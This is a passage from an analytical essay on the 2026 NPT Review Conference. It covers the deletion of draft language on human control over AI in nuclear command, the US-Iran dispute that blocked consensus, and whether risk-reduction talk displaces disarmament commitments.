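A phrase of about the same length replaced the ten words on human control that Elbahtimy quotes from Rev.2, so the wish for a shorter document cannot explain the change. Elbahtimy expected the deletion to ease the objections of states reluctant to accept "binding constraints on military AI", though an outcome document would not have been legally binding.

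Rauf places the deletion one draft later, in Rev.4, the final version of 22 May. The evidence for Rev.3 is stronger, because Elbahtimy published his comparison of Rev.2 and Rev.3 on 21 May, before the final version existed, and he quotes both the old wording and the new. The United Nations compared only the first and last drafts, so its account is consistent with either date. That account also shows that Rev.4 kept the phrase about risks and benefits, so Rauf slightly overstates the change when he writes that the language was "dropped entirely".

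Viet removed the text on human control before the final overnight cuts because he had decided that a document without it had a better chance of adoption. In those later cuts, made the night before the last day, he dropped paragraphs on North Korea, nuclear sharing and the principles for protecting Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

### Whether Russia was alone

Sethi and Samudra report that Russia objected that the reference to human control was unnecessary. They do not say whether its delegate explained why. Russia might have argued that it had already promised in its national report to give human judgment a decisive role.

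That would be a weak argument, because the five states' promises differ widely. A sentence in the outcome document would have given all the parties a common text to cite to each of the five. Russia had complained in earlier debates that the usual terms for human control were undefined, and "unnecessary" may have been a more polite way of making that complaint.

Commentators disagree about whether Russia was the only state to object. Rauf writes that Russia "alone" opposed the AI language in the earlier drafts and insisted on wording so hedged that it meant nothing. Sethi and Samudra name no other objector, but they conclude that the nuclear-armed states together refused even soft wording and intend to keep human responsibility for nuclear use "as a bargaining chip for future negotiations".

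The public record supports Rauf on who objected. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had affirmed a broader version of human control in a joint statement to the same committee. The Arms Control Association's report on the third week dates the statement to 1 May, so the three states had taken their position before Viet wrote his first draft. Flatoff and Kimball date it to 21 May, the day of the deletion, but the British delegate read it in Main Committee I, which had finished its work by 15 May.

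China's view is harder to establish. It had complained in 2025 about "meaningful human control", but Viet avoided that phrase, and China's reported objections to his drafts concerned arms control talks, no-first-use and the production of fissile material. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five worked together to remove specific commitments from the text, but the commitments they describe were meant to reduce the number of nuclear weapons and the states' reliance on them. This is not evidence that the five also worked together against the AI language.

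None of this proves that the other four wanted to keep the AI language. From 19 May they could have told Viet privately that they would accept its deletion, and Elbahtimy refers to reluctant "states" in the plural without naming them. None of the five had voted for the General Assembly's resolution on human control. On the last day, the American delegate said that his government had been ready to join a consensus on Rev.4, which did not contain the AI language. Nobody has reported that France, the United Kingdom or the United States defended that language in the closed sessions.

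The bargaining-chip explanation seems less convincing, because three of the five had already made the promise publicly and asked for nothing in return. More likely, they did not mind leaving the matter to national policy, where each government can write and revise its own wording. As long as Russia was objecting, they could let the text go without opposing it themselves.

### The sentence on Iran

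The dispute that ended the conference began on its first day, when the United States led a lengthy objection to Iran's nomination as one of the conference's vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and further strikes followed between February and April 2026. The sites were under IAEA safeguards, and according to Rauf, the strikes caused the agency to lose track of nuclear material in Iran. The agency's governing board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The United States and many of its allies wanted the conference to express concern about the breach, while Iran wanted it to condemn the attacks.

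Viet gave each side something in the zero draft. He criticised Iran by name for not meeting its safeguards commitments, but also noted "grave concerns" about the attacks on its facilities and asked states to show restraint. Each government rejected the passage about its own conduct. In Rev.1 Viet put the passage on attacks in general terms, without naming a country, and described Iran's case more mildly, with support for a diplomatic solution. Iran was displeased to lose the reference to the strikes, and still refused any text that named it and mentioned concerns about its nuclear programme.

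In Rev.3, Viet took out the appeal for diplomacy and wrote that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Elbahtimy considers this much tougher in tone than the earlier drafts, but short of the condemnation that some Western and Gulf states had demanded. Viet may have hoped it would be acceptable because it required little new of Iran. When it joined the treaty, Iran promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and it has always described its programme as peaceful.

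But every other non-nuclear-weapon state had made the same promise, and the sentence singled out Iran. "Never" is also stronger than the treaty, which allows a party to withdraw. From Iran's point of view, the conference would have been lecturing the state whose facilities had been bombed while saying nothing specific about the states that had bombed them. The United States argued that Iran had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose and was denying inspectors access and information, so a review that did not mention Iran would have ignored the most serious compliance question before the conference.

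In Rev.4, which Viet issued around midnight before the last day, only the paragraph containing this sentence was in brackets, which usually show that negotiators have not agreed on a passage. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran, while Iran rejected that language and objected to the removal of the earlier text on the attacks. At the end of the morning session, Viet announced that there was no consensus and that he needed more time for consultations. When the plenary resumed at about 5 p.m., he told delegates that he would not put the document forward.

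Viet, the conference president, could have forced either Iran or the United States to reject the text in front of everyone. Iran would have had to reject it if he had proposed it with the sentence on Iran, and the United States would have had to if he had taken the sentence out. As Elbahtimy points out, the president's drafting would have decided which government took the blame. Viet said afterwards that he had wanted to remain neutral, and some delegations thanked him for not deepening the divisions.

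The United States and Iran blamed each other. The American delegate said that Iran had held the treaty's members "hostage" and that other parties had bowed to a violator. Iran's delegate said that 168 students had been killed in their classrooms when the American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February. Viet did not meet the press until nine that evening, according to UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026). He insisted that no one had blocked consensus, because there had been no consensus to block.

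He also said that more than one section had caused difficulties, though he called the language on Iran "a very important reason" for the failure. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026) also treats the dispute as clearly part of the reason and notes that many delegations criticised the final text in their closing remarks. European states, Japan and South Korea were unhappy about the overnight cuts. Many non-nuclear-weapon states had lost most of what they wanted on disarmament. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* reported that disarmament advocates already considered the draft weak before the last revisions, and Elbahtimy found widespread indifference to the draft's fate among the treaty's traditional supporters.

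A compromise on Iran would have removed the biggest obstacle, but another government might still have objected, though probably not over AI. The remaining text on AI was so undemanding that no delegation is reported to have opposed it. Russia praised the final draft and regretted that Viet had not put it to the conference.

### Whether the language could have survived

Even if the United States and Iran had reached an agreement on the last day, the conference would have adopted only the phrase about risks and benefits, because Viet had removed the language on human control the day before. To be adopted, that language would have had to survive the closed talks of 19 and 20 May, and there is some reason to think it could have.

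Opposition from one nuclear-weapon state was not always enough to remove language from the draft. The United States tried to remove the language supporting the nuclear test ban treaty, but Flatoff and Kimball credit the vast majority of states with stopping it. The final draft still stressed that nuclear-weapon states need to ratify that treaty. A reference to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also stayed in, although France had declared it unacceptable and the United States had also opposed it.

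Russian objections did remove other paragraphs. Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea pushed to keep a call on North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons, but Russia declared the issue closed, Iran supported Russia, and the paragraph was deleted. The references to Zaporizhzhia were also removed. Broad support was therefore not enough to save a paragraph, and it probably mattered how much the supporters were willing to risk. The test ban has had an organisation, a monitoring system and thirty years of diplomacy behind it, whereas human control over nuclear weapons had appeared in a draft outcome document for the first time two weeks earlier.

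The AI paragraph's supporters also had other priorities. South Korea cared intensely about North Korea. Switzerland was trying to save the wider risk reduction section, from which Viet had just removed references to notification agreements and low levels of alert. Mexico used its closing statement to attack the weakening of the language on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. Neither Elbahtimy nor Flatoff and Kimball report that any delegation made human control a condition for accepting the document. Dropping it was an easy concession for a president who needed Russia's consent on Ukraine and much else.

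The Rev.2 wording would have been difficult to keep over a determined Russian objection, because it covered nuclear weapons at all times and demanded control that was both full and effective. A sentence requiring human control only over the decision to use the weapons might have fared better. China had accepted that principle with the United States in 2024, Russia's national report seems to go at least as far, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised more. Russia could hardly have caused the conference to fail over a sentence so close to its own stated policy. It is not known whether anyone proposed such a compromise in the closed sessions.

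The parties will have to start again at preparatory meetings in Vienna in 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030, before the next Review Conference in New York in 2031. They set this schedule on the last morning. The Netherlands and other states had suggested dropping one of the preparatory meetings and holding the next conference a year earlier, but the proposal found little support. Rauf suspected it was a ploy to reduce the pressure on NATO's nuclear policies.

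The United Nations (2026) has published a "Final Document" of the 2026 conference, but it contains no agreed conclusions on AI or any other substantive issue. Its three parts cover the organisation of the meeting, the papers issued there, and the summary records and list of participants. A delegation that wants human control in the next outcome document can quote Rev.2 as a precedent, but others can reply that the president removed the wording four days later.

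## Whether talk of AI and risk reduction displaces disarmament

When Viet removed human control from the draft outcome document on 21 May 2026, he also cut most of its disarmament commitments, but he kept a list of voluntary ways to reduce nuclear risk. This fitted a complaint that many non-nuclear-weapon states and campaigners had made for years. They say that governments talk about safer command systems, responsible behaviour and strategic stability instead of carrying out the disarmament that Article VI requires. The complaint combines four claims that need different evidence:

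- Talk about AI and nuclear risk uses up meeting time that delegates could spend on disarmament.
- Talk of "responsible" custody makes it look legitimate to keep nuclear weapons.
- Governments make disarmament wait for strategic stability.
- Text about risk reduction replaces text about disarmament.

Most critics object to risk reduction or great-power dialogue in general. Few oppose rules on AI, and many have asked for them.

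### Meeting time

Ray Acheson, who leads Reaching Critical Will, a project of the women's peace organisation WILPF, comes closest to making the claim about time. Just before the 2026 conference, Acheson wrote in WILPF's newsletter that the nuclear-armed states' interest in transparency measures looked like "a disingenuous way to distract from their failure to disarm". Acheson was writing about national reports and question sessions, not AI. The same issue recommended that the conference adopt the transparency proposal of Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland, so Acheson seems to have distrusted the nuclear-armed states' motives more than the measures themselves.

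AI has taken up little of the agenda. None of the 44 working papers that Reaching Critical Will lists for the 2024 session has AI or emerging technology in its title. Three titles mention nuclear risk, and all three papers came from states without nuclear weapons: the New Agenda Coalition, the parties to the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone, and a group that included Austria, Ireland and Mexico. The Non-Aligned Movement submitted eight papers, including one titled *Nuclear disarmament*, and submitted another with that title in 2025 as the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties. Titles are a crude measure of what delegates discuss, but these do not suggest that AI was displacing other topics.

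Time was short in 2026. At the plenary of 18 May, Viet said he would not convene the conference's drafting committee that week because it had no nominee for chair, according to the United Nations transcript. The first amendment delegates discussed was a Russian proposal to remove the word "disarmament" from a description of the treaty, so at least some of the time went on disarmament. Viet had opened the meeting by telling delegates, "We know where each delegation stands," and a few more hours would probably not have helped.

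A narrower version of the claim may still be true. A small foreign ministry might have only one official for all nuclear questions, and a week spent on a paper about AI would leave that official less time for warhead reductions. But governments can set priorities. New Zealand's *Main Committee 1 Statement* (2026), delivered on 1 May by a delegate pressed for time, lists six things that an outcome on disarmament must contain at a minimum. AI is not among them, although the New Agenda Coalition, to which New Zealand belongs, had asked for human control the day before.

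### "Responsible" custody

In the same speech, New Zealand said that the five nuclear-weapon states should make progress on arms control, "not least to substantiate their claims to being 'responsible'". This is a mild form of the criticism, because it accepts that a state with nuclear weapons could be responsible.

In its statement of 30 April, the New Agenda Coalition (2026) said that governments incorrectly present nuclear weapons as an acceptable response to insecurity, when the weapons help cause it. Mexico, a member of the coalition, made a similar argument about talks among the P5. According to Rauf, it said that calls for dialogue are not disarmament measures and may "idealise a supposed stability predicated on nuclear weapons". Neither passage is about AI, but officials raised a related concern about AI in closed meetings with Su and colleagues. They said that stressing human control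 could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

A promise of human control concerns how a state runs its arsenal. If parliaments and other governments come to judge nuclear-weapon states by how well they run their arsenals, a state could satisfy them without giving up any warheads. WILPF reported, with some scorn, that France told the 2026 conference it fully complied with its disarmament obligations while also announcing an "upward adjustment" of its arsenal. But in that account France did not base its claim on its handling of AI, and it would very likely have said the same if nobody had ever promised human control.

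It is also hard to show that careful custody of nuclear weapons prevents reductions. In a paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative wrote that progress had stalled after decades of reductions in nuclear arsenals. Washington and Moscow dismantled thousands of weapons during those decades, and they had a crisis hotline throughout.

The wording of a commitment on AI can make it less likely to displace disarmament. Ireland (2026) asked Main Committee I for human control over nuclear weapons and their control systems "pending their elimination". This phrase makes human control a temporary safeguard, so a government that accepted it could not easily present a well-supervised arsenal as the final goal. The General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command contains a similar limit, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states voted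 for it.

### Waiting for strategic stability

The claim that governments make disarmament wait is the best documented of the four, because several governments say so. In Rev.1, Viet added phrases such as "urgently" and "at an early date" to the disarmament section. According to the Arms Control Association, some nuclear-weapon states, including France and Russia, objected that the additions would "disconnect disarmament efforts from the strategic context".

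China made a similar argument. It told the conference on 12 May that disarmament must maintain global strategic stability and leave no country less secure, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. China's delegate had said in an earlier speech, published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), that changes in international security had "severely worsened the environment for advancing nuclear disarmament", and blamed a nuclear superpower for much of this.

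NATO put risk reduction before disarmament in its statement of 30 April. *Dokumentation der 11. Überprüfungskonferenz zum Vertrag über die Nichtverbreitung von Atomwaffen* (Hund, 2026), a German record of the conference, translates parts of the statement. NATO asked for steps on transparency and risk reduction to rebuild trust, and said that disarmament could not move forward without trust. Germany's position was less straightforward. It said that a dangerous environment made arms control and the prospect of disarmament more necessary, but also that it had to concentrate on strengthening deterrence.

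The New Agenda Coalition called such arguments "unconvincing and at odds not only with history" but with the treaty's legal obligations. The historical point is a good one, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed their first limits on strategic arms in 1972, in the middle of the Cold War. Ireland also reminded the conference that the NPT itself was a product of crisis. The Non-Aligned Movement's legal argument, as Rauf summarises it, is that non-nuclear-weapon states did not make giving up the bomb conditional on the great powers' sense of security, so the five nuclear-weapon states cannot delay disarmament until they feel safe enough.

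Other governments made similar arguments in the general debate. Brazil rejected "geopolitical determinism" and argued that political decisions can reshape the security environment. Thailand said that more arms and fewer commitments would not repair that environment. Armenia considered the disarmament provisions especially important when the security environment is bad. These arguments don't depend on AI and predate the debate about it. *Rain or shine, the NPT must be implemented* (Acheson, 2019) compared the duty to disarm to that of American postal workers, who are supposed to deliver the mail in any weather.

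Much of this dispute comes from confusing the prediction that governments will find it easier to reduce their arsenals once they trust one another with a legal rule that they need not pursue disarmament until then. New Zealand accepts the prediction, since it told the conference that strategic dialogue and mutual confidence-building are "necessary elements" for multilateral arms control to succeed. But New Zealand and its partners reject the rule, and Article VI does not contain it.

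Russia came close to asserting such a rule on 18 May. Viet's text described the NPT as the cornerstone of a "disarmament and non-proliferation regime", and the Russian delegate wanted to delete "disarmament and". He argued that the treaty establishes no nuclear disarmament regime because Article VI places nuclear disarmament in the context of general and complete disarmament. China supported the change, while South Africa and Mexico wanted to keep Viet's wording. Russia was not trying to remove all mention of disarmament, since it offered to call the treaty "the foundation for the pursuit of nuclear disarmament" instead, a phrase from the zero draft.

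Article VI lists negotiations on nuclear disarmament and negotiations on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, but does not make the first depend on the second. The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion, on the duty to conclude disarmament negotiations, supports this reading. Under Russia's position, by contrast, nuclear disarmament might have to wait until states had also agreed to give up most of their conventional weapons.

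France and Russia are right that a government will not scrap weapons it thinks it needs to survive. But the states asking for better conditions have more influence over those conditions than anyone else. As Sethi and Samudra point out, the nuclear-weapon states want to link their obligations to a security environment they themselves create. Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States bombed Iran, and China is building up its arsenal. If each can cite the others' behaviour as a reason to wait, they can put off disarmament indefinitely.

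### From "risk reduction" to "strategic risk reduction"

In the zero draft, Viet wrote that measures to reduce nuclear risk cannot replace efforts towards the total elimination of nuclear weapons. Hund compares this with the last draft, in which Viet wrote that "strategic" risk reduction cannot replace efforts towards their "ultimate and complete" elimination, but is important and contributes to it. Russia had asked for "ultimate and complete" instead of "total", and Rauf interprets that wording as putting off elimination indefinitely.

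The New Agenda Coalition objected to the change to "strategic risk reduction". Sethi and Samudra quote it as calling this a "speculative approach" that allowed "more conditionalities at the will of nuclear-weapon states". The coalition added that states could not wait for "a speculative state of so-called strategic stability" before making progress. It was criticising the word "strategic" and the conditions it might bring, not measures that make an accident or false alarm less likely.

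Governments use the terms "nuclear risk reduction" and "strategic risk reduction" loosely, and no agreed definition separates them, but they suggest different dangers. A fire in a store of nuclear warheads near a town is a nuclear risk but has little to do with strategy. A false warning of a missile attack during a crisis is both a nuclear and a strategic risk. Strategic risk reduction mainly concerns this second kind of danger, in which one nuclear-armed state misjudges another. Its usual remedies, such as hotlines and talks on doctrine, would do nothing about the fire.

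The text on humanitarian consequences narrowed in a similar way. Viet's early drafts referred to the consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons, as the 2010 conference had. By the last draft this had become "nuclear war". Sethi and Samudra think the change implies that some uses short of war might be acceptable. The drafters may not have meant this, but the old wording would cover a single weapon fired at a ship, and the new wording arguably would not.

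France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which support risk reduction, wrote in 2022 that it does not replace disarmament obligations. The Stockholm Initiative, also a supporter, made the more modest claim that managing emerging technologies can support Article VI without directly implementing it. Viet's drafts show that an assurance like the three states' can affirm the principle of disarmament without protecting specific measures. His first and last drafts both included a similar sentence, but he removed most of the concrete disarmament commitments in between. The Stockholm Initiative's claim is harder to fault, since it never offered human control as a disarmament measure.

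### The drafts of May 2026

Comparing the five versions of the outcome document partly tests the claim that text on AI and risk reduction replaces text on disarmament. The table combines comparisons by Hund, Rauf, the Arms Control Association, Elbahtimy and the United Nations.

| Draft | Disarmament commitments | No first use | New START | Risk reduction | Human control and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
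| Zero draft, 6 May | Elimination is the only absolute guarantee; indefinite extension does not mean indefinite possession | The five should declare it and adapt their doctrines and forces | Regret at its expiry; the US and Russia should negotiate a successor | The five should agree on measures needed to prevent nuclear war | Human control at all times |
| Rev.1, 13 May | More urgency; "lack of progress" in good-faith negotiations | States should adopt it pending elimination | The US and Russia should keep the old limits voluntarily until there are wider agreements | Same request in the drafts before and after | AI named as a risk |
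| Rev.2, 17 May | Undertaking to eliminate arsenals "recalled", not reaffirmed | Uncertain | The US and Russia should keep the old limits voluntarily | The five should agree on measures, including low alert levels and data exchange | "Full and effective" human control |
| Rev.3, 21 May | Most concrete commitments gone | Uncertain | Absent | The five should "explore voluntary measures" | Emerging technologies as a topic for discussion |
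| Rev.4, 22 May | Article VI and the test ban kept; urgency and the sentence on indefinite possession absent | Absent | Absent | Voluntary "strategic" measures, with more on crisis communications and military contacts | As in Rev.3 |

The zero draft was quite specific. Salisbury CND's *President of the NPT Review Conference responds to push for NFU* (2026) quotes the draft's demand that every nuclear-weapon state promise no first use and change its doctrine and forces to match. The British campaign group credits this to pressure from China, the Non-Aligned Movement, legislators and campaigners, though it may overstate the campaigners' influence because it is one of them. The Arms Control Association quotes the paragraph on New START, in which Viet wanted a successor treaty to cover all types of nuclear weapons, deployed or not. Viet removed the no-first-use language after Rev.1, but the five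 comparisons do not establish in which draft.

Observers also differ over how much of the earlier commitments the last draft kept. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that it would have formally reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010, while Rauf says that it merely "recalled" them. On 18 May Egypt had asked on behalf of the Arab Group for the 2000 undertaking to be reaffirmed, because it feared that "recall" would suggest a weaker commitment.

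The AI language does not fit the claim of replacement, because it strengthened and weakened along with the disarmament text. In Rev.1, Viet added urgency to the disarmament section and named AI as a risk. By Rev.3 he had cut both. The language on human control was treated like a disarmament commitment, probably because it also asked the nuclear-weapon states for something definite.

The general text on risk reduction gained emphasis as the disarmament text shrank, but it also became weaker. The United Nations found that Rev.4 put greater emphasis on risk reduction than the zero draft, with fuller references to crisis communications, contacts between militaries and confidence-building. However, the measures were now voluntary and no longer included low alert levels or data exchange. A government that cared only about preventing an accidental war would also have preferred Rev.2.

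Part of the apparent growth may be due to the document getting shorter. According to Hund, the text fell from 13 pages to seven, so a passage that stayed the same length would take up nearly twice as large a share of the last draft as of the first.

Risk reduction did take disarmament's place in a limited sense. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) quotes paragraph 4 of the last draft, which asks the five nuclear-weapon states for dialogue to "reduce strategic risks". It says this "could facilitate future arms control discussions, and help progress towards nuclear disarmament". Dialogue comes first, and arms control discussions and then disarmament may follow. Kimball sees this language as replacing a commitment to begin disarmament negotiations. But the zero draft had already asked the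 five for dialogue, and urgently, so the paragraph did not simply replace negotiations with dialogue.

A better explanation is that the five resisted all definite obligations, and the voluntary text survived because it obliged them to do little. The objections to urgency, no first use and human control did not all come from the same governments. Elbahtimy reports that, on New START, Washington regarded the old bilateral framework as out of date. These objections had little in common except that each government was objecting to a demand on itself.

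Viet's account after the conference fits this explanation. In remarks reported in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), he said the five had a growing shared interest in nuclear risk reduction but were often reluctant to accept disarmament proposals that most parties supported. He saw the shared interest as an area of agreement that others should not overlook. A critic could cite the same remark as evidence that the five prefer risk reduction as the easier subject.

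The drafts cannot show that the risk reduction text caused the loss of anything else. Viet made many changes at once, after two days of closed meetings, and no published record shows what each delegation demanded or offered in them. By 15 May none of the nuclear-armed states had publicly objected to the request that the United States and Russia keep to the New START limits, according to the Arms Control Association, but the request was gone six days later. Someone may have traded it for softer language on risk, or one government may have refused it outright, and the drafts don't show which.

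Pressure outside the meeting rooms may also have mattered. In its announcement of a talk by Acheson, Princeton SGS, a university programme on science and global security, mentions reports that some nuclear-armed states and their allies pushed other governments to change their positions and retract statements. If the reports are accurate, this pressure would explain the weaker disarmament text even if talk of risk reduction had no effect.

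Establishing that talk of AI and risk reduction has displaced disarmament would take a different kind of evidence. A delegate might confirm that a group had given up its demand for a New START successor in return for text on crisis hotlines. Or a series of conferences might show that disarmament commitments usually survived when risk reduction was not under negotiation and usually disappeared when it was. Three consecutive failed conferences, each with its own dispute, are not enough.

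At the 2022 conference, a commitment to arms control dialogue was dropped even though the drafts had no paragraph on AI in nuclear command. The first draft committed the five to "a dialogue to establish a multilateral nuclear arms control framework", according to LCNP (2022), a group of American lawyers who work for disarmament. The final draft omitted this commitment. China's long-standing refusal to join arms control talks, which it maintained during the conference, seems enough to explain the omission. The comparison is only partial, because the final draft did include other dialogue on doctrine and emerging technologies.

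Even if risk reduction did not push disarmament measures out of the text, it can make their loss easier to present as progress. The Arms Control Association's *What the NPT RevCon Tells Us About the Nuclear Disarmament Deficit* reports that the US State Department portrayed the language on dialogue as a success after the 2026 conference, though the association disagreed. A document with neither disarmament measures nor risk reduction would have been much harder to praise.

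### Why the critics ask for rules on AI

Many of the governments that make these complaints also want the conference to deal with AI. In its statement of 30 April, the New Agenda Coalition dismissed the argument about security conditions. In the twelfth of its 13 recommendations, it also asked nuclear-weapon states that have integrated AI into their command systems to ensure human control and oversight. Mexico, which warned against idealising nuclear stability, sponsored the General Assembly resolution on the subject. The Non-Aligned Movement, which insists that disarmament is unconditional, supported human control in 2026.

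The coalition's interest in AI risks is more compatible with its demand for disarmament than it may seem. It put AI near the end of a list that began with reaffirming past commitments and drawing up detailed plans for elimination, and it described other risk measures, such as taking weapons off high alert, as "interim" steps. Dismantling some twelve thousand warheads would take time, and until they are gone, the people of Ireland or Brazil would suffer from an accidental nuclear war along with everyone else.

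Nuclear risk is also one of the critics' main arguments for disarmament. The full title of the New Agenda Coalition's *Failure by the nuclear-weapon States to progress their nuclear disarmament obligations* (2024) includes the claim that this failure is "contributing to unprecedented levels of nuclear risk". On this view, AI in a warning system is one more reason to doubt that deterrence will work forever. The three nuclear-weapon states draw the opposite lesson, that a promise of human control shows they can manage the danger.

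The critics also want a text that asks something of the nuclear-weapon states. In their 2022 paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States described what they already did and called it responsible. The New Agenda Coalition wanted the whole conference to make a request of the nuclear-weapon states, and other parties could then raise it at each review. But the request applies only to states that "have integrated" AI, so a government could avoid it by saying that its software is not AI or by refusing to say what it has installed.

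The campaign group Reaching Critical Will went further than the coalition. In recommendations for the conference, printed in WILPF's newsletter, it said that nuclear-armed states must not put AI into their command systems at all and must maintain meaningful human control over the weapons. It also said that states proposing risk reduction measures should make clear that these do not substitute for disarmament. A government following all of this advice would ask for both strict rules on AI in nuclear command and the elimination of nuclear weapons. Viet's last draft included neither request.
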